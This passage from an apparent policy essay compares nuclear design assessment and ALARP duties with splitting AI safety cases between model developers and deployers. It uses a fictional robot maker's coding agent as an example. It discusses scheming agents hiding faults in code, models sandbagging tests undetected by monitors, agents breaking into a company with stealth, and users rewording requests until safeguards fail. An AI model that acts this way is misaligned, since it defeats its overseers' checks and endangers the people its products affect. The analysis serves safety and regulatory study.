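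His most far-reaching proposal was to replace the gross disproportion test with ordinary proportionality. He cited Lord Mance, who in a 2011 Supreme Court case called the phrase "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. Lawyers disagree about whether that remark binds other courts. In the previous section's invented example, a measure costing £30 million had a £6 million benefit at the more populous site. The company had to adopt it at the design stage under the suggested tenfold factor, but could refuse it under his proposal because the cost exceeded the benefit.

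The Taskforce also wanted the government to direct ONR to treat any risk in the broadly acceptable band as ALARP unless there were strong reasons not to. This would make it easier to divide the demonstration between vendor and licensee, because a vendor that showed a risk was that low throughout its site envelope would normally have finished its argument, and the licensee would not have to look again for cheap improvements. The change would also weaken the present rule that even a very small risk must be reduced if this is reasonably practicable.

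### The replies and the changes so far

EDF supported the Taskforce, according to the West Somerset Free Press article *Hinkley Point C owner backs call for changes to nuclear power regulations*. EDF's example was a six-year dispute over equipment to keep fish away from Hinkley Point C's water intakes, which is an environmental issue, not an ALARP one. ONR (2025) said it was ready to remove unnecessary burdens while maintaining rigorous safety standards.

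The campaign group Stop Sizewell C had already disputed the diagnosis in its *Evidence to Nuclear Regulatory Task Force* (2025), which maintained that ONR's regulation was generally proportionate and warned that calling it excessive could damage public confidence in nuclear safety. 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* objected on legal grounds that if ministers treat caution as inefficiency, they change the standard by which regulators judge what is proportionate, and may also weaken the regulators' independence.

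The government accepted the recommendations in principle and published its plans in March 2026 in *Building our nuclear nation*. Ministers undertook to define the gross disproportion test in legislation, but did not promise to abolish it. They would first consult on how to keep the same level of protection, and hoped to finish by the end of the year. The definition is meant for employers in the nuclear industry, although Nail (2025) had pointed out in *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* that the question matters well beyond that industry.

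Ministers also appointed a panel of experts to define which nuclear risks are broadly acceptable, tolerable or intolerable. They ruled out changing the legal dose limits or the method for estimating harm from small doses. The panel was due to report by June 2026, but ONR was still waiting for its conclusions when it consulted on new assessment principles in July.

The 0.1 millisieverts that ONR proposed there for the criticised benchmark corresponds, by the same arithmetic as before, to a risk of about 5 in a million a year, which is above the level HSE has called broadly acceptable. ONR is therefore moving the dose below which its inspectors look no further, before the panel has said what counts as broadly acceptable.

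Since March 2026, under the government's plan, ONR has been the single point of contact for major projects that involve several regulators. Operators have promised to simplify their safety cases, with new methods fully in place by mid-2027, according to ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026). ONR has also begun revising its guidance so that companies, not inspectors, identify the good practice that applies to them. That puts more responsibility on the vendor during GDA and on the licensee, which must later decide whether the vendor's choices suit its site.

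## The case for dividing an AI safety demonstration between developer and deployer

Nuclear vendors and licensees divide the safety case for a single power station, and two groups of safety researchers have proposed that AI companies divide theirs in a similar way. Both groups drew on how engineers assure parts, such as motors and microchips, that a supplier sells without knowing what its customers will build. ONR does not assess such parts in GDA, but suppliers in other industries have written safety documents for them for decades.

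### Upstream and downstream safety

Safety engineers normally assess a system in the setting where people will use it. For a self-driving car, that includes the road layout and the speed limits. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, a 2025 paper by McDermid, Jia and Habli of the University of York, calls this "downstream" safety. Researchers who study the most advanced AI models usually set the particular use aside and ask, for example, whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. The paper calls this "upstream" safety.

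A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' records needs safety work on both the model and its use in the hospital, because a model that refuses to explain how to make a bomb may still leave an allergy out of a summary. McDermid and colleagues suggest connecting the two kinds of work in a modular safety case. The developer would write the argument about the model, and the builder of the whole system would refer to that argument wherever the system relied on the model.

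*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the modules might fit together. One module covers the whole system, including its hazards and safeguards such as backup equipment, monitoring and human oversight. Another covers the general-purpose model (roughly, a foundation model), including its dangerous capabilities and the guardrails that limit them. The evidence for that module comes from tests, independent audits and red teaming, in which specialists attack the model to find its weaknesses.

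Habli and colleagues wrote when safety cases for general-purpose models dealt almost exclusively with large-scale dangers, and they saw major gaps between that work and the harm a model might do inside an ordinary product. Their structure shows where a developer's argument would go in a deployer's safety case, but the developer would still have to say something useful about a product it had never seen. Suppliers in other industries do this by writing down their assumptions.

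### Parts sold without a fixed use

Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, a supplier can develop a "safety element out of context", such as a microchip for a car that has not been designed yet. The supplier decides what a typical car would require of the chip, designs the chip to meet those requirements, and records its assumptions of use. For instance, it might assume that the car will switch to a backup within 50 milliseconds of the chip reporting a fault. A carmaker that buys the chip has to check each assumption against its own car. If one does not hold, the carmaker must change the car, ask for a different chip, or show that the mismatch does not matter.

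EN 50129, a European standard for railway signalling equipment, has a similar mechanism called safety-related application conditions. These are rules the railway must follow for the supplier's safety case to remain valid, such as how often staff must test the equipment. The standard also distinguishes three levels of safety case, for a product, a type of application, and a single installation. For AI, these might cover a model, that model set up to write software, and one company's use of it, so more than two companies could share the work.

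IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, on which many industries have based their own. A supplier that follows it provides a safety manual for its part, which explains what the part does, how it can fail, how often it is likely to fail, and what tests the user must carry out. The builder of the whole system uses the failure rates to calculate how reliable it will be. An AI developer would struggle to supply such a rate, because how often a model makes mistakes depends on what its customers ask it to do.

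Under all three standards, whoever builds the whole system remains responsible for showing that it is safe. The supplier's work can also be harder than it looks. McDermid and colleagues report that, in their experience with an electric motor, covering every possible use was harder than analysing one. An unexpected stop may do no harm in a desk fan but could kill someone if the motor drives a cooling pump. An unexpected start may be harmless in the pump but dangerous in a machine that someone is cleaning. A reactor vendor can cover many sites by designing for the strongest gust on any of them, but the motor has no single worst use that covers the others.

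### A robot maker buys a coding agent

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommended that AI developers supply component safety cases with their models. They reached this view by playing the parts of people at RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work beside humans in places such as car factories. RobotCorp's chief executive wants to speed up programming with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software, which uses Google's Gemini 2.5 model.

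RobotCorp already has an adequate safety case for human-written software, so the team had to consider only the new dangers the agent might bring. It focused on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its user does not share. For example, a scheming agent might hide a fault in the software that controls a robot's arm.

The team chose scheming partly because Google DeepMind had already published a safety case about it for Gemini 2.5. DeepMind claimed that scheming could not lead to severe harm when Google used the model internally. If that argument had also worked for RobotCorp, the company could have used it as a component safety case and concentrated on its own robots.

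It did not work, mainly because DeepMind's claim relied on Google's own staff and monitoring systems, which RobotCorp would not get with the model. The two companies also had different harms in mind. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", and reviewers took it to mean damage of more than $1 billion. RobotCorp's limits were a loss of $10 million or a single death, so on that reading DeepMind's claim could hold even if a robot killed a worker. DeepMind's argument also had unresolved weaknesses, some of which DeepMind had listed itself.

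Stephen Barrett had also led the earlier review of DeepMind's case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found it unclear whether DeepMind's claim covered only the language model or also its memory, tools, guardrails and scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent. DeepMind gave few details about which teams would use the model, for what, and under what supervision, so the reviewers could only infer that Google employees might use it. DeepMind had not written the case for customers, so its limited use to RobotCorp is unsurprising, but a customer would need answers to the same questions.

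### Which arguments a customer can reuse

Whether a customer can reuse a developer's argument depends on what kind of argument it is. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues distinguish four kinds in *Safety Cases* (2024). An inability argument is that the AI system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without supervision. A control argument is that it could not do so given the measures around it. A trustworthiness argument is that it could but would not. The fourth kind relies on the judgement of credible AI advisers.

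An inability argument is the easiest for a customer to reuse because it does not depend on who supervises the system. To make one, the developer asks a red team to identify ways of causing a catastrophe and to design tasks that any system capable of causing one in those ways should be able to do. The developer then trains the model on those tasks. If the model still fails, the developer has some reason to think that no customer will get it to succeed. The argument weakens if someone later builds a much better scaffold.

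DeepMind presented its case as an inability argument, but Barrett and colleagues think it was a control argument because it relied on Google's supervision. They also doubt that developers can keep making inability arguments for the most capable models for much longer. They point to OpenAI's agents, which showed stealth and awareness of their situation when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. A trustworthiness argument that held in every setting would serve customers just as well, but Barrett and colleagues know of none.

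That leaves control arguments, which a customer can reuse only if it has the same controls or can show that its own are as good. The paper therefore proposes that each developer state the conditions under which its claim holds and what the customer must do to meet them. Developers would also describe how the model can fail, including ways it might scheme, so that customers do not have to work this out themselves. They would provide test results that a customer can use to judge how capable an opponent its controls have to withstand, and name the exact version and set-up of the model tested.

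### What RobotCorp had to do by itself

Without a usable component safety case, the team drafted its own control argument. Its main claim was that the chance of unacceptable harm from the agent over three months would be less than 1 in 10,000. It divided this allowance between three causes:

1/20,000 (human malice) + 1/40,000 (the agent's mistakes) + 1/40,000 (scheming) = 1/10,000

The team worked out only the argument about scheming. To prevent harm from faulty software, it relied mainly on physical limits on the robot, which would protect people even if the software was wrong, and on checks of the agent's code before it entered a product. Several automatic tools would examine the code, and two engineers would review each change that mattered to safety, forming their own view before seeing the agent's explanation.

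The draft has large gaps. It gives no derivation for the figure of 1 in 10,000. It allots the whole scheming allowance to faulty product software, leaving nothing for harm the agent might do directly to RobotCorp's own systems. RobotCorp is fictional, and nobody had built the controls or gathered the evidence for them. The exercise therefore does not show that a robot maker could use a coding agent safely.

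The exercise shows how much a customer has to work out when the developer supplies no component safety case. Four people with varied backgrounds spent 12 weeks on it, with help from a research leader and the developer of their method. They began by asking whether RobotCorp could use Gemini throughout the company. They then narrowed the question to the team that writes product software, and finally to whether RobotCorp should keep paying to develop the controls. A small business without safety engineers would probably make less progress.

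### Related proposals for regulation

Other authors have proposed dividing legal duties or permissions without asking companies to share a safety case. The closest to GDA is *Certified Safe* (2024), which recommends that a regulator approve each advanced model before its developer may use or release it. The certificate would set requirements for how the model is deployed, much as a DAC holds only for certain sites. *Certified Safe* also warns that a company could ignore the requirements or secretly substitute a different model.

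The campaign group ControlAI proposes a separate licence for companies that build applications on a model that already has one. Approval would be automatic unless the application significantly increased the model's capabilities. A company that retrained a model to write better computer viruses would not get automatic approval, but RobotCorp would, even if it used an unchanged model in a place where the model's mistakes could injure people. ONR, by contrast, examines a new site even if the licensee has not changed the reactor.

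The European Union's AI Act already gives different duties to different companies. Teichmann (2026) divides those companies into model providers, fine-tuners (who train an existing model further), integrators and deployers. He argues that each company's duties should reflect its control over the system, ability to foresee harm, benefit and capability. One reason to give the model provider some of the duties is that a general-purpose model's capabilities can make it dangerous whatever its intended use (*Catastrophic Liability*, 2025).

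Nobody appears to have proposed GDA itself for AI, so no published criticism has tested the comparison below. *From Power Source to Waste Burden* (Mbioh, 2025) discusses both GDA and AI, but only because Britain may use small reactors to power AI data centres.

### The counterparts of GDA's documents

In a version of GDA for AI, the model's developer would act as the vendor and the deployer as the licensee. The table shows what the main documents might contain if Google were the developer and RobotCorp the deployer. Most of the controls come from the draft by Barrett and colleagues. They report that developers do not currently offer component safety cases.

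| In GDA | AI counterpart | For the robot maker |
|---|---|---|
| Design reference | A named model version with its safeguards | The exact version of Gemini, its safety training and the filters that Google runs |
| Generic site envelope | Assumptions of use | Only the product team uses the agent, which cannot approve its own code or alter the tools that check it |
| Assessment findings | Duties passed to the deployer | Hide faults in test code and measure how many the checks catch; rehearse suspending the agent and withdrawing its code |
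| Site-specific safety case | The deployer's own safety case | Evidence from both companies that the robots remain safe around people |

Google could not freeze the whole system because it could control only the model and the safeguards it runs itself, while RobotCorp would choose the scaffold and decide what the agent may read or change. The team therefore made its claim only for a particular combination of model version, scaffold and permissions. If any of these changed, the agent could suggest code but not add it to the product until RobotCorp had repeated its checks.

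A licensee has to show that its site lies inside the site envelope, but RobotCorp would have to make the assumptions of use true, and keep them true, by restricting the agent and reviewing its code. On a busy day, an engineer might approve a change without reading it, which would put the company outside the assumptions even though the model had not changed.

A developer can also set limits that deployers do not control. Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case allows for the improvement they expect over one year as people find better ways to prompt a model and build scaffolds around it. If the improvement exceeds this allowance, the developer has to write a new safety case. For RobotCorp, this means Google's safety case could lapse because another company invented a better prompting method or scaffold.

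As with assessment findings, Google would have to complete its own share before passing duties to RobotCorp. It could ask RobotCorp to measure how many hidden faults its reviewers catch, because the result depends on those reviewers, but it could not ask RobotCorp to ensure that the agent never schemes, because RobotCorp cannot inspect or retrain the model.

### The argument in five premises

Suppose that the ALARP duty applied to AI as it does to nuclear power. The argument for dividing the demonstration would then have five premises:

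1. The developer can take some safety measures that the deployer cannot, and the deployer can take others that the developer cannot.
2. The developer can set limits in advance on how people will use the model.
3. Each deployer can judge the risk of its own use separately from everyone else's.
4. The model that the assessors examined stays the same, or changes only under control.
5. Deployers are competent to carry the duty, and someone has the power to refuse them permission.

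If all five are true, the developer can show that the risks of using its model can be reduced to ALARP within the assumptions of use. Each deployer can then show that its own risks have been reduced to ALARP.

For reactors, the premises hold reasonably well, although the third is weaker where several plants share a site. The first premise gives the reason for dividing the work. If one company could take every useful measure, regulators could give it the whole duty. The remaining premises determine whether the two judgements together make a complete demonstration. If the second were false, for example, Google could assess the model carefully on assumptions that few of its customers met.

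*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives some reasons for doubt. People keep discovering what a model can do after its release, and its behaviour depends closely on the prompts, tools and documents around it, so its uses are harder to bound and assess. Someone other than the system's owner may also update the model, which bears on the fourth premise. The fifth premise depends on whether deployers have anything like a nuclear licensee's expertise, and on whether anyone could stop them from deploying.

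### Sorting the safeguards

Testing the first premise means asking which company could apply each safeguard in use or under discussion. The table assumes that the developer runs the model on its own computers and sells access to it.

| Who can apply it | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| Only the developer | Removing dangerous material from the original training data; training the model to refuse harmful requests before release; testing it with its safeguards switched off; protecting it from theft; spotting misuse spread across several customers' accounts |
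| Only the deployer | Choosing which staff, data and tools the model can reach; training the people who check its work; adding physical limits to a machine; preparing to work without the model |
| Either or both | Filtering requests and replies; monitoring use; giving the model standing instructions; limiting how much each person can use it |
| Neither | Controlling the materials needed for a weapon; checking who orders dangerous DNA |

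Several of the developer's safeguards depend on access that customers do not have. RobotCorp cannot remove documents from training data it has never seen, or test Gemini with Google's filters switched off unless Google allows it. Some safeguards also require seeing activity across many customers. A person planning an attack might put harmless-looking questions to several products, and each deployer would see only one.

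The developer may also be the only company that can react in time. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sketches an argument that a model's safeguards keep the risk of large-scale misuse below a set level. It allows the developer one month, an arbitrary figure, to notice a growing risk and change how it offers the model. A deployer could stop using the model during that month, but could not repair the safeguards for anyone else.

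The deployer's safeguards depend on things the developer cannot control. Google cannot fit a mechanical stop to a RobotCorp arm or decide how many engineers check the code, but RobotCorp can, even if it doesn't know why the agent made a mistake. The first premise is therefore true, and it remains true when developers publish their models for anyone to download, although the division of work changes. Whoever downloads a model can run it without the developer's filters and may be able to train it to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer can still choose the training data and test the model before release, but the deployer has to do most of the filtering and monitoring.

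Some safeguards belong to neither the developer nor the deployer, so they do not fit the argument for dividing a safety case between the two. For example, a law that requires DNA suppliers to check their customers might reduce the risk from a model with dangerous knowledge of biology. A developer could cite the law in its safety case, but neither it nor the deployer could make sure that suppliers obeyed. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes safety engineering for AI as covering the broader context in which a system operates as well as the system's own parts. If two companies divide the safety case, neither may be responsible for some of that context.

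### Safeguards that either company could apply

If either the developer or a deployer could apply a safeguard, whether the ALARP test requires it can depend on which of them is responsible for it. In an invented example, 1,000 companies use the same model, and a new filter would prevent £30,000 of harm in each company's product. Each company would pay £500,000 to build its own filter. With a gross disproportion factor of ten, the test could require it to spend at most £300,000, so it could refuse. The developer could build one filter for everyone for £20 million. If it had to count harm in its customers' products, the benefit would be £30 million and the limit £300 million, so it would have to build the filter.

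A deployer can sometimes add a safeguard more easily than the developer because it knows its own product. RobotCorp could write a simple rule that blocks any code that makes an arm move faster than a safe speed. To do the same, Google would have to learn the safe speed of every customer's robots. Regulators who wanted to divide the demonstration would therefore need a rule assigning responsibility for shared safeguards, or each company could leave them to the other.

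Some safeguards need work from both companies. Habli and colleagues describe an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The system could recommend a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. Doctors recognise the danger, but engineers have to add a penalty for the error to the system's training. Similarly, RobotCorp knows which software faults could injure a worker, while Google decides how to train Gemini.

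Safeguards can also share weaknesses. RobotCorp might use another copy of Gemini to check the agent's code, but both copies could miss the same fault, just as the UK EPR's two computer systems might have shared a software error. The team's draft therefore requires several checking tools that do not miss the same faults, and does not count any tool the agent helped to write. To choose such tools, RobotCorp needs to know what Google's own safeguards tend to miss. Google cannot work out how much harm a better safeguard would prevent at RobotCorp without knowing how many faults RobotCorp's checks already catch.

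## Whether the uses of a model can be bounded and its risks judged one deployment at a time

A reactor vendor can use a list of numbers, such as the strongest gust and the highest air temperature, to describe a site it has never seen. To divide an AI safety demonstration, a developer would have to describe its customers' uses in a similar way. Each customer would also have to be able to judge the risk of its own use without considering anyone else's.

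### What would replace the flood height

Some features of a deployment do come in degrees. A developer could limit how many people use the model, how long it works before a person checks the result, and what it can access. Access can range from only holding a conversation to reading a company's files, changing them, or using the open internet.

Giving a model more access can increase some risks and reduce others. A model that can change files can do more damage than one that can only read them, so a developer that tested for sabotage with every permission switched on would also cover more restricted uses. But a hospital's model that cannot open the allergy records may recommend a drug that the patient cannot take.

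It is harder to set a limit based on users' skill, because a beginner has the most to learn from a model but an expert can do more with what it provides. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 would give only limited help with chemical and biological weapons to people who otherwise lacked the ability to make them, but was uncertain how much it might speed up people who already had some expertise.

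The biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND studied transcripts from a 2025 laboratory trial with novices and found that AI models often gave the novices wrong advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. A trained biologist might notice such mistakes, and a leading specialist might not need the advice. The worst case could therefore be a user of intermediate skill, just as the worst case for ground stiffness can be an intermediate value, so a developer would have to test the model with several kinds of user.

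Developers can also set limits by choosing their customers. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, to organisations it had approved. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) as the company's main model, GPT-6 Astra. The two differ only in the limits on their answers and the rules on who may use them. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of a set of questions about biological risk, compared with 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Customers must have a legitimate mission in the life sciences and control who has access, and qualified people must review the model's results before using them in experiments.

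OpenAI has in effect approved one design for two kinds of site, which supports the premise that developers can bound uses in advance. But it did this by checking each organisation, which it cannot do for a chatbot that anyone can open. Its checks also do not limit what people can obtain elsewhere, or from OpenAI later. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*, models that OpenAI put on general sale in November 2026 had hacking abilities comparable to those of a model it had restricted to vetted security teams two weeks earlier.

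### Whether safety belongs to the model

Some researchers doubt that a developer can say much about safety without knowing how a model will be used. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2024 AI Snake Oil essay *AI safety is not a model property* that most questions about AI safety make sense only in a particular context.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link. The email may look like any message about an urgent deadline. The danger is in the web page behind the link, which the criminal never has to show the model. A developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Similarly, a person planning a biological attack could ask mostly ordinary questions about biology, and someone spreading disinformation could ask for accurate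 news summaries and add the misleading context later.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They first included sexual images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew that example when a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the subject consented. They still thought it worthwhile for a developer to block all nude images, because users lose far less from this than they would from a block on all emails.

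Comparing drawbacks in this way resembles an ALARP judgement. A blanket refusal is a safeguard, and its drawbacks include the harmless requests it blocks. A developer can make the decision once for all customers if it would be the same for each. Blocking every email would be grossly disproportionate for almost any product. Blocking nude images would take little away from most products, but it would hamper one that teaches anatomy. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, similarly concludes that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that blanket rules do not help decide which belong where.

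Narayanan and Kapoor do not leave safety entirely to deployers. They point out that whoever runs a model can review hundreds of requests from one account, which reveals much more about a user's purpose than a single request does. They also limit their argument mainly to misuse and think it applies less strongly to accidents.

### How far inability arguments still reach

An inability argument does not depend on where a model is deployed, because a model that cannot do something harmful in any setting cannot do it in a customer's product. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* gives the example of a system "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used". A system that is capable of serious harm but restricted stays safe only if nobody removes the restrictions or steals the weights.

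A model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out. The paper nevertheless uses refusal training to support its example of inability. GPT-Rosalind-6 is a counterexample, because it refuses less than GPT-6 Astra even though OpenAI did not train it further. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts each refusal as a correct answer, to estimate the ability that refusals may hide. Infobae reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85% on this measure, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of high capability.

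OpenAI can no longer make an inability argument about hacking for its most capable models. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework. By September it had decided that the model had. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model at this level that has suitable tools can find previously unknown flaws and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems, without a human directing each stage. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that both models it released in November are also at this level.

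Inability arguments are slightly easier to make in biology and chemistry. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as able to help people make known weapons but not new ones. It reached the same conclusion about a more powerful model, Mythos 5, but its system card, *Claude Fable 5*, calls this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if its safeguards were removed.

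The remaining claim, about new weapons, is narrow. It depends on where Anthropic sets the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic has reworded that threshold, which once referred to helping expert teams with moderate resources. To meet it now, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording appears harder for a model to meet. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of a later model, noted how heavily Anthropic's judgement depends on labour-intensive tests.

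Models may also hide what they can do. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company's monitors did not detect GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforming in tests that pushed it to do so. This does not show that the model underperforms when nobody asks it to. Training a model on the dangerous tasks can bring out hidden abilities, but Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not fully understand when this works. Barrett and colleagues add that a model might use strategies no human would, so comparing it with a capable person could understate the risk. They saw a strong case for dropping the inability argument from RobotCorp's safety case.

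A developer that gives up an inability argument has not shown that its model is dangerous. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* records that in 2025 the company treated the product as highly capable in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The laboratory trial also gives some reason to doubt that models can give such help, though it tested models from 2025. But uncertainty defeats an inability argument, because the developer has to show that the model cannot do the harm.

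The argument still works for weaker models. Clymer and colleagues recommend showing a margin of safety, meaning that a model fails even at much easier versions of the dangerous task. Their example of a model unlikely to cause a catastrophe is GPT-2, an early language model. A company that only needs to sort its post could choose a similarly weak model and would not need a developer's control argument. ONR's preference for eliminating a hazard over controlling it would support that choice. Clymer and colleagues expect the argument to fail for systems able to do half of all intellectual work, which would probably have some dangerous abilities.

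### Users who look for the weak point

An earthquake does not look for the weakest part of a reactor, but a user may search for the weakest safeguard on a model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a filter fails to stop one harmful request in 1,000. If a user can keep rewording the request, and each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

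1 − (1 − 1/1,000)ᵏ

If a model's safeguards fail on one attempt in 1,000, and attempts are independent, a user who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That user can then publish the wording, and the next person may need only one attempt. The failure rate that a developer measures before release is therefore a poor guide to how often determined users will succeed.

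An adversary can also make unlikely conditions coincide. GNSL could assume that an extreme gust and an extreme earthquake would not happen together, but an attacker can choose a request that the model handles badly, send it through the product with the weakest filter, and do so when nobody is watching. Testing each condition separately would miss that combination.

Developers can respond by testing what happens after one safeguard has failed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of the same model with different safeguards switched on. With OpenAI's outer filters disabled, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological security screening. The version with all its safeguards refused every time, so testing only the finished product would have missed the weakness. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version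 that refused every request even without the filters.

Restricting a model to customers in certain professions, such as scientists, does not exclude everyone who would misuse it. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

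### Whether misuse belongs under ALARP

ONR leaves nuclear security outside the ALARP test on the grounds that nobody can estimate the risk from a deliberate attacker. The same reasoning applies to AI misuse. The chance that someone will use a model to attack a water company depends on who wants to do so and what other tools they have, and it could change overnight if someone published a way around the model's safeguards.

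A second reason to keep serious misuse outside the test is that a safeguard's benefit is the harm it averts, and an attacker whom one model refuses may use another. Each developer could then argue that its own safeguard would avert almost no harm because a rival sells a similar model. If every developer argued this way, none would have to install the safeguard, although safeguards on all the models might prevent an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend judging a model by the risk it adds to what people can already do. That is a sensible way to study the effect of a release, but as a legal test it would let developers justify weak safeguards by pointing to their rivals' weak safeguards.

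The alternative is the approach ONR uses for security, in which the government specifies the threat and the company shows that its protection is good enough. Developers' thresholds are already somewhat similar, since OpenAI's "High" level for biology describes help to a novice and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons describes a well-resourced team. But the companies write the thresholds themselves and can reword them.

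A company that has met a fixed standard has no duty to add even a cheap improvement. ALARP would require that improvement, and relevant good practice could guide the company even if nobody could calculate the risk. For serious misuse, a minimum standard set by government would probably work better if companies also had a duty to follow good practice. Ordinary mistakes, such as leaving an allergy out of a summary, can stay under ALARP.

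A model that acts against its developer's wishes doesn't fit neatly as either an accident or an attack. Nobody intends the harm, as in an accident, but the model may search for weak points as an attacker would. OpenAI designed its protections for GPT-6 Astra to work against both misuse and misaligned behaviour by the model. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that engineers have historically treated safety cases and security cases as separate fields, despite efforts to combine them. For a misaligned model, a company could not estimate either the frequency of attacks or the ordinary failure rate, so a regulator would probably have to set the minimum standard here too.

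### An invented example: a million deployments

The figures in this example are invented. A million companies use the same model, and in each company there is a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million that the model will cause a harm worth £1 billion. The gross disproportion factor is again ten, and each safeguard would remove the whole risk it addresses. The most the ALARP test could require is then:

limit = 10 × yearly chance × £1 billion × number of deployments covered

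| | One deployer | The developer, for all deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of harms a year | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 |
| Value of preventing them | £100 a year | £100 million a year |
| Limit | £1,000 a year | £1 billion a year |
| Cost of the safeguard | £5,000 a year | £50 million a year |
| Decision | May refuse | Must adopt |

Each deployer can correctly refuse its safeguard, even though a £1 billion harm should be expected about once every ten years across all the deployments. The refusals would be correct even if one company owned every deployment, because a million safeguards at £5,000 each would cost £5 billion a year, five times the combined limit. The assessment should also consider the developer's safeguard, which can cover every deployment for £50 each. That safeguard would be required even if it prevented only 5% of the harm. If it prevented half, it would be required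 even under an ordinary cost-benefit test.

The developer must therefore apply the test to any safeguard that protects many deployments, and must count the harm it would prevent in all of them. Deployers should apply it to safeguards that work only in their own products. Lawyers have a related principle, the "least cost avoider", which places a duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor mention it when they argue that companies that run models should monitor and report misuse.

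Comparing each deployment with numerical benchmarks would hide the problem. At the £2 million per death used in an earlier example, a harm of £1 billion corresponds to 500 deaths. ONR's lower benchmark for an accident that kills 100 people or more is 1 in 10 million a year, so the risk from each deployment would exactly equal that benchmark. The combined risk of 1 in 10 would be 10,000 times the upper benchmark. If a regulator accepted Fingleton's proposal that any broadly acceptable risk should normally count as ALARP, and applied it to each deployment, nobody would have to reduce the risk further.

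A shared safeguard does not always become cheaper per deployment as more companies use it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% of the computing power used by the activity being monitored. The estimate varies between tasks and comes from OpenAI's own training and testing. If the same percentage applied to the invented deployments, monitoring one that used £10,000 of computing a year would cost £2,000, above the £1,000 limit, even if the developer had a million customers. The developer would have to monitor only deployments that used £5,000 of computing or less, unless it could find a cheaper method or identify the riskier customers.

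The third premise still holds for many ordinary harms. A wrong entry in one hospital's records mainly affects that hospital's patients, and its staff can judge the risk without knowing how a bank uses the same model.

### When many deployments fail together

The example does not depend on whether the harms happen separately. Suppose a shared flaw makes deployments fail in groups of 1,000. Each deployment still has a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million, but there are now 1,000 groups, so the chance that some group fails is 1 in 10,000 a year. The harm would be £1 trillion. The expected harm is the same as before:

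1/10,000 × £1 trillion = £100 million a year

1,000 simultaneous harms would probably cost more than 1,000 separate ones. If one hospital's system fails, other hospitals can take its patients, but not if their systems have failed too. If the combined harm were three times as great, the expected harm would be £300 million a year and the developer's limit £3 billion. A deployer that counted only its own £1 billion would miss the extra £200 million, because no single deployment causes it.

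Many regulators also want large accidents to be much rarer than small ones, as ONR's benchmarks illustrate. Clymer and colleagues recommend the same for AI. They suggest that developers measure how often separate failures occur and show that these are unlikely to coincide, then look for each cause that could produce many failures together. For example, an attacker might find a request that defeats the same safeguard in every product. A deployer could not look for these causes on its own, because it cannot see which weaknesses its product shares with others.

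A second AI product is also a poor backup if it uses the same model as the first, because the two can fail in the same way. Only the developer, or a regulator with information from several developers, could tell deployers which products were likely to fail together.

### Hazards before any deployer exists

ONR can spend four years assessing a reactor design before anyone is in danger, because the assessment does not require a working reactor. An AI developer has to build and run a model to find out what it can do, and by then the model may be able to cause harm. Some of the risk therefore arises before any deployer is involved.

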